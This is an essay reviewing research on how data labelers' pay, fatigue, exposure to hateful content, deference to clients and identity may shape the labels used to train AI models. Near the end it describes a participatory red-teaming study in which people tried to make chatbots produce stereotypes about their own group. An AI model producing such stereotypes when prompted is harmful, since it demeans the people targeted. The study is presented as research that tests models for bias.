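Clear instructions may improve labelers' accuracy more than extra pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen randomly gave 307 people precise rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard for labeling images. Everyone received £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. People with precise rules were 14% more accurate than those with the vague standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by 3%. The group with both precise rules and the bonus was right about 87% of the time but took the longest, at 3.4 seconds per image. Accuracy here meant applying the client's definition correctly, whether or not the definition was good.

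Comparisons between real workforces are harder to interpret. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), a company's own staff earned an hourly wage, while outside workers earned a fixed amount for each conversation they produced. The researchers thought paying per conversation encouraged quantity over quality. But the staff also did most of the reviewing and may have preferred their own conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pay.

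None of these experiments put anyone's livelihood at risk. A proofreader whose work Ho and colleagues rejected would have lost 50 cents and some reputation, while Esther could lose the money for her son's food. Workers on such platforms have reason to worry about rejection. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who commission data work. The paper describes a known abuse in which clients reject legitimate work in bulk to avoid paying for it. None of these pay experiments examined the effect on a trained model's behavior.

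### Fatigue and haste

Labelers usually speed up as they work, which may be because they have learned the task rather than because they are tired. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people looked at 15 pairs of posts and decided which one in each pair a moderator should review first. They averaged 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 seconds on the last. The researchers attributed the change to growing familiarity with the task. Someone who knows the policy can apply it faster without making more mistakes.

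The pattern of labels can help distinguish practice from fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average, but by the sixth and seventh batches the average was between 1.7 and 1.9. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common, mainly for two of the labelers. Their agreement with each other fell most steeply in the same batches. We would expect this if tired people had started clicking without thinking, but three people are too few to show how common it is.

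A better test is to show people the same item twice without telling them. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled examples of a common writing habit, partly by whether they found each one annoying. Each saw 80 examples again, and one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67. Neither showed a clear tendency to become more or less annoyed over time. But one called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. That change could have come from their mood, the earlier labels or something else that happened between the two days. A study that looked only for fatigue within a single day would have missed this change.

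People's judgments of harm can vary even more. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. The less consistent half of the labelers in this dataset rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

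If haste makes labelers inconsistent, it might therefore also make them too lenient. But Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary anyone's working conditions. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that labelers who rate nearly everything close to 100 seldom contradict themselves, so the consistent group may include more people who are strict about everything. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent labelers would improve a reward model.

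*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between labelers, cites research suggesting that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may increase agreement for the wrong reasons. Employers could easily mistake this agreement for good work. For example, if five hurried labelers mark any message containing the word "kill" as a threat, they will all wrongly mark "this heat is killing me" as one.

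These studies resemble ordinary labeling more than the experiments on pay do, because they track people through real labeling tasks. But most of the material was harmless, and no manager forced exhausted people to continue. The researchers also didn't compare models trained on the early labels with models trained on the late ones.

### Repeated exposure to hate and false claims

Labelers who read hate speech every day may become numb to it. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two national surveys in Poland, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. In the surveys, people who encountered hate speech more often tended to be less sensitive to it and more prejudiced against its targets, but that could also be because prejudiced people spend more time where hate speech is common. In the experiment, participants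 repeatedly exposed to hate speech became less sensitive to it and more prejudiced than a comparison group.

This evidence suggests that an experienced labeler might mark fewer messages as hateful than a new one. But the participants did not have to classify the hate speech they encountered. Marking each message as hateful regularly reminds a labeler that hate speech is wrong, which might slow or even prevent the numbing. The experiment was also brief and small, and nobody has used it to predict how months of labeling would affect a model.

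There is better evidence that moderation work can change people's beliefs about facts. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, even if it is false. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested 199 employees of a moderation company, most of them in India and the Philippines, and found that false claims they had seen at work later seemed more believable to them. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, thinking about accuracy when they first read a claim eliminated the effect.

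These moderators did a job much like harmful-content labeling, but the experiments measured their belief in factual claims, not their moral views. Journalists have described more extreme changes. In 2019 Casey Newton reported in The Verge that some Facebook moderators in Phoenix had come to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed, and that one had begun to question the Holocaust. Such reports show that individual moderators can change in this way, but not how often they do.

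Exposure to harmful content could affect a chat model in two ways. Labelers might spend months classifying violent messages and then move to comparing chatbot answers, or they might read distressing requests while making the comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that companies don't publish how often the same people do both jobs. To test their prediction that strained labelers favor comforting answers, researchers would need records of what individual labelers had seen, which only the companies have.

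### Acting under orders

A labeler who must apply the client's rules may feel less responsible for the result. In *Coercion changes the sense of agency in the human brain*, Caspar and colleagues (2016) had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing keys that could take a small sum of money from the other person or give them a painful electric shock. Sometimes the volunteers chose which key to press, and sometimes an experimenter told them which to press.

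Each press also produced a tone after a short delay, and the volunteers estimated its length. People usually experience the delay as shorter when they feel in control of an action. The volunteers judged it longer when following orders, and their recorded brain response to the tone was weaker. Caspar and colleagues concluded that orders reduce people's sense of responsibility for what they do.

The volunteers had agreed to take part, and the experimenter gave instructions without threatening to punish them. Despite the paper's title, this was not coercion in the sense of a threat to make someone worse off. A labeler who would lose their pay for disobeying is under more pressure. The experiment measured how people experienced their actions, not whether orders changed their view of right and wrong. A labeler might feel no responsibility for marking an affectionate slur as hate speech while still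 believing the label is wrong.

Researchers could check for this by asking people for both the label the policy requires and their own opinion. Caspar and colleagues' experiment involved no labeling and no AI model, so it supports only the idea that people can distance themselves from what they do under orders.

### Money worries

Poverty might impair judgment by taking up people's attention. Mani and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty impedes cognitive function*, asked shoppers in New Jersey to imagine a car repair that cost either $150 or $1,500, and then gave them tests of reasoning and attention. Imagining the expensive repair made poorer people do worse but had little effect on richer people. The researchers also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before and after the harvest, and the farmers did worse before it, when money was short.

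Later research has been less consistent. Wicherts and Scholten reanalyzed the data from the shoppers and found that the main result was no longer statistically clear when they used actual incomes instead of dividing people into rich and poor. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income American households to be surveyed before or after payday and found no difference in cognitive test performance. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychological effects of scarcity, and the results included both clear replications and clear failures.

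An experiment with Indian factory workers is closer to labeling. Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Do financial concerns make workers less productive?*, studied people who earned a fixed amount for each disposable plate they made, and paid some of them, chosen at random, part of their wages early. Those workers used the money to pay off debts and buy essentials, then produced about 7% more and made fewer careless mistakes. An outsourcing firm could run a similar test by paying a random half of its labelers early and comparing how the two halves label the same messages.

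Together, these studies suggest that urgent money problems can distract some people, which would mostly add random mistakes to their labels. They don't suggest that poor people have worse moral judgment. None of the studies involved AI training data, and their participants were poor but had not been confined or threatened.

### When the client decides the categories

Labelers' values can affect a model only if the task lets them use their own judgment. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that the clients' interests and priorities largely determined how workers interpreted the images. Clients supplied the categories, managers passed them on, and workers mostly accepted them as normal. The researchers argued that earlier studies had paid too much attention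 to labelers' personal biases and too little to the people who gave them instructions.

*The hidden health dangers of data labeling in AI development* (Arroyave Bernal, 2024) describes similar deference among labelers in Colombia, many of them migrants working through humanitarian employment programs. The client decided the categories beforehand. One worker told Arroyave Bernal that "one had to remain neutral", even though some of the tweets contained pornography and disturbing images. The worker believed that being influenced by the content would lead to bad labels. Arroyave Bernal found that labelers talked more about the need to stay neutral than about their mental health.

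Workers may defer to the client's definition because they trust it or because they need the money. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, concludes that the threat of nonpayment leads workers in poorer countries to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the client wants. But the review draws on earlier research, much of it interviews and fieldwork, and doesn't measure how many labels would change if payment were guaranteed.

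How much a task leaves to the labeler's judgment also depends on the developer. Coyne compares two projects from 2022. DeepMind asked labelers whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, such as one against threatening statements. Anthropic asked which answers were more helpful or harmful, and it did not select workers by how much they agreed with its researchers. Labelers' own values could influence their judgments much more easily in Anthropic's project.

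If precise rules determine almost every label, a frightened labeler may give the same answers as a secure one. The model would then learn the values of whoever wrote the rules, and pressure on labelers would matter mainly in tasks that leave more to their judgment, such as choosing the more decent of two replies.

The fieldwork is closer to vulnerable labelers' situation than any of the laboratory experiments, since it describes people doing paid labeling for real clients. But Miceli and Arroyave Bernal did not compare the same workers with and without pressure, or examine how the labels affected a finished model.

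### How much depends on who the labelers are

Differences between groups of labelers offer a rough standard of comparison. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that religious people, transgender women, gay people and people with only a high school degree tended to see more hate speech than other labelers. Labelers as a whole tended to underestimate hate against migrant workers and transgender people. An underestimate here is a lower rating than other groups gave, which isn't necessarily wrong.

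Such differences can affect a model's output. Munir and Mah's review describes a system called Jury Learning, which predicts how individual labelers would judge a comment and lets a developer choose whose predicted votes to count. Changing whose votes counted altered 14% of the system's decisions about whether comments were toxic. No comparable figure exists for labelers who work under threat, so we can't say whether pressure or identity matters more.

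Identity also doesn't have a fixed effect on judgments. In *Activating the Annotator*, half of the participants had direct experience of the subject they judged, for instance because they had migrated or belonged to a minority religion. They found the posts more relevant to their lives than the others did, but didn't rate them as clearly more or less harmful. The conversation before labeling was associated with higher harm ratings. Among people without the relevant experience, it also increased the share of written reasons that mentioned any part of their background, such as their class or the region where they grew up, from 10% to 48%.

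A developer who checks only the average rating can miss these changes. On posts about religion, the conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.53 to 3.33. On posts about gender, the average barely changed, but the ratings spread further apart because some people found the posts more harmful and others less.

Working conditions may also determine how much labelers draw on their own experience. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 labelers to note which parts of their identity had influenced each judgment. Some then revised their judgments. Others were reluctant to engage, partly because the subject was personal and partly because they were used to online work that rewards speed over reflection. A firm that recruits survivors of domestic violence for their knowledge of threats could lose most of the benefit if it gives them only ten seconds per message.

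People's experience of discrimination can also help them test models. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (February 2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans regard as inferior, and had them try to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Participants used their experience to devise prompts, including some that might reveal subtle assumptions about their competence. They said the work gave them a sense of agency, but it also caused stress and negative thoughts about their group.

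The study had no comparison group of people from prestigious universities, so it can't show that the participants found more problems than outsiders would have. It also didn't test whether the participants' prompts made a model safer. However, Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated the same conversation as more harmful when it contained stereotypes about their own group.

The participants had far more protection than most of the labelers in earlier sections. The recruitment notice warned them about offensive content. The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and told them where to find counseling. Participants received $38 for one session of two to two and a half hours. A refugee who had to write racist prompts every day to keep a job might have the same knowledge of discrimination, but would be exposed to much more offensive content and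 be much less free to stop.
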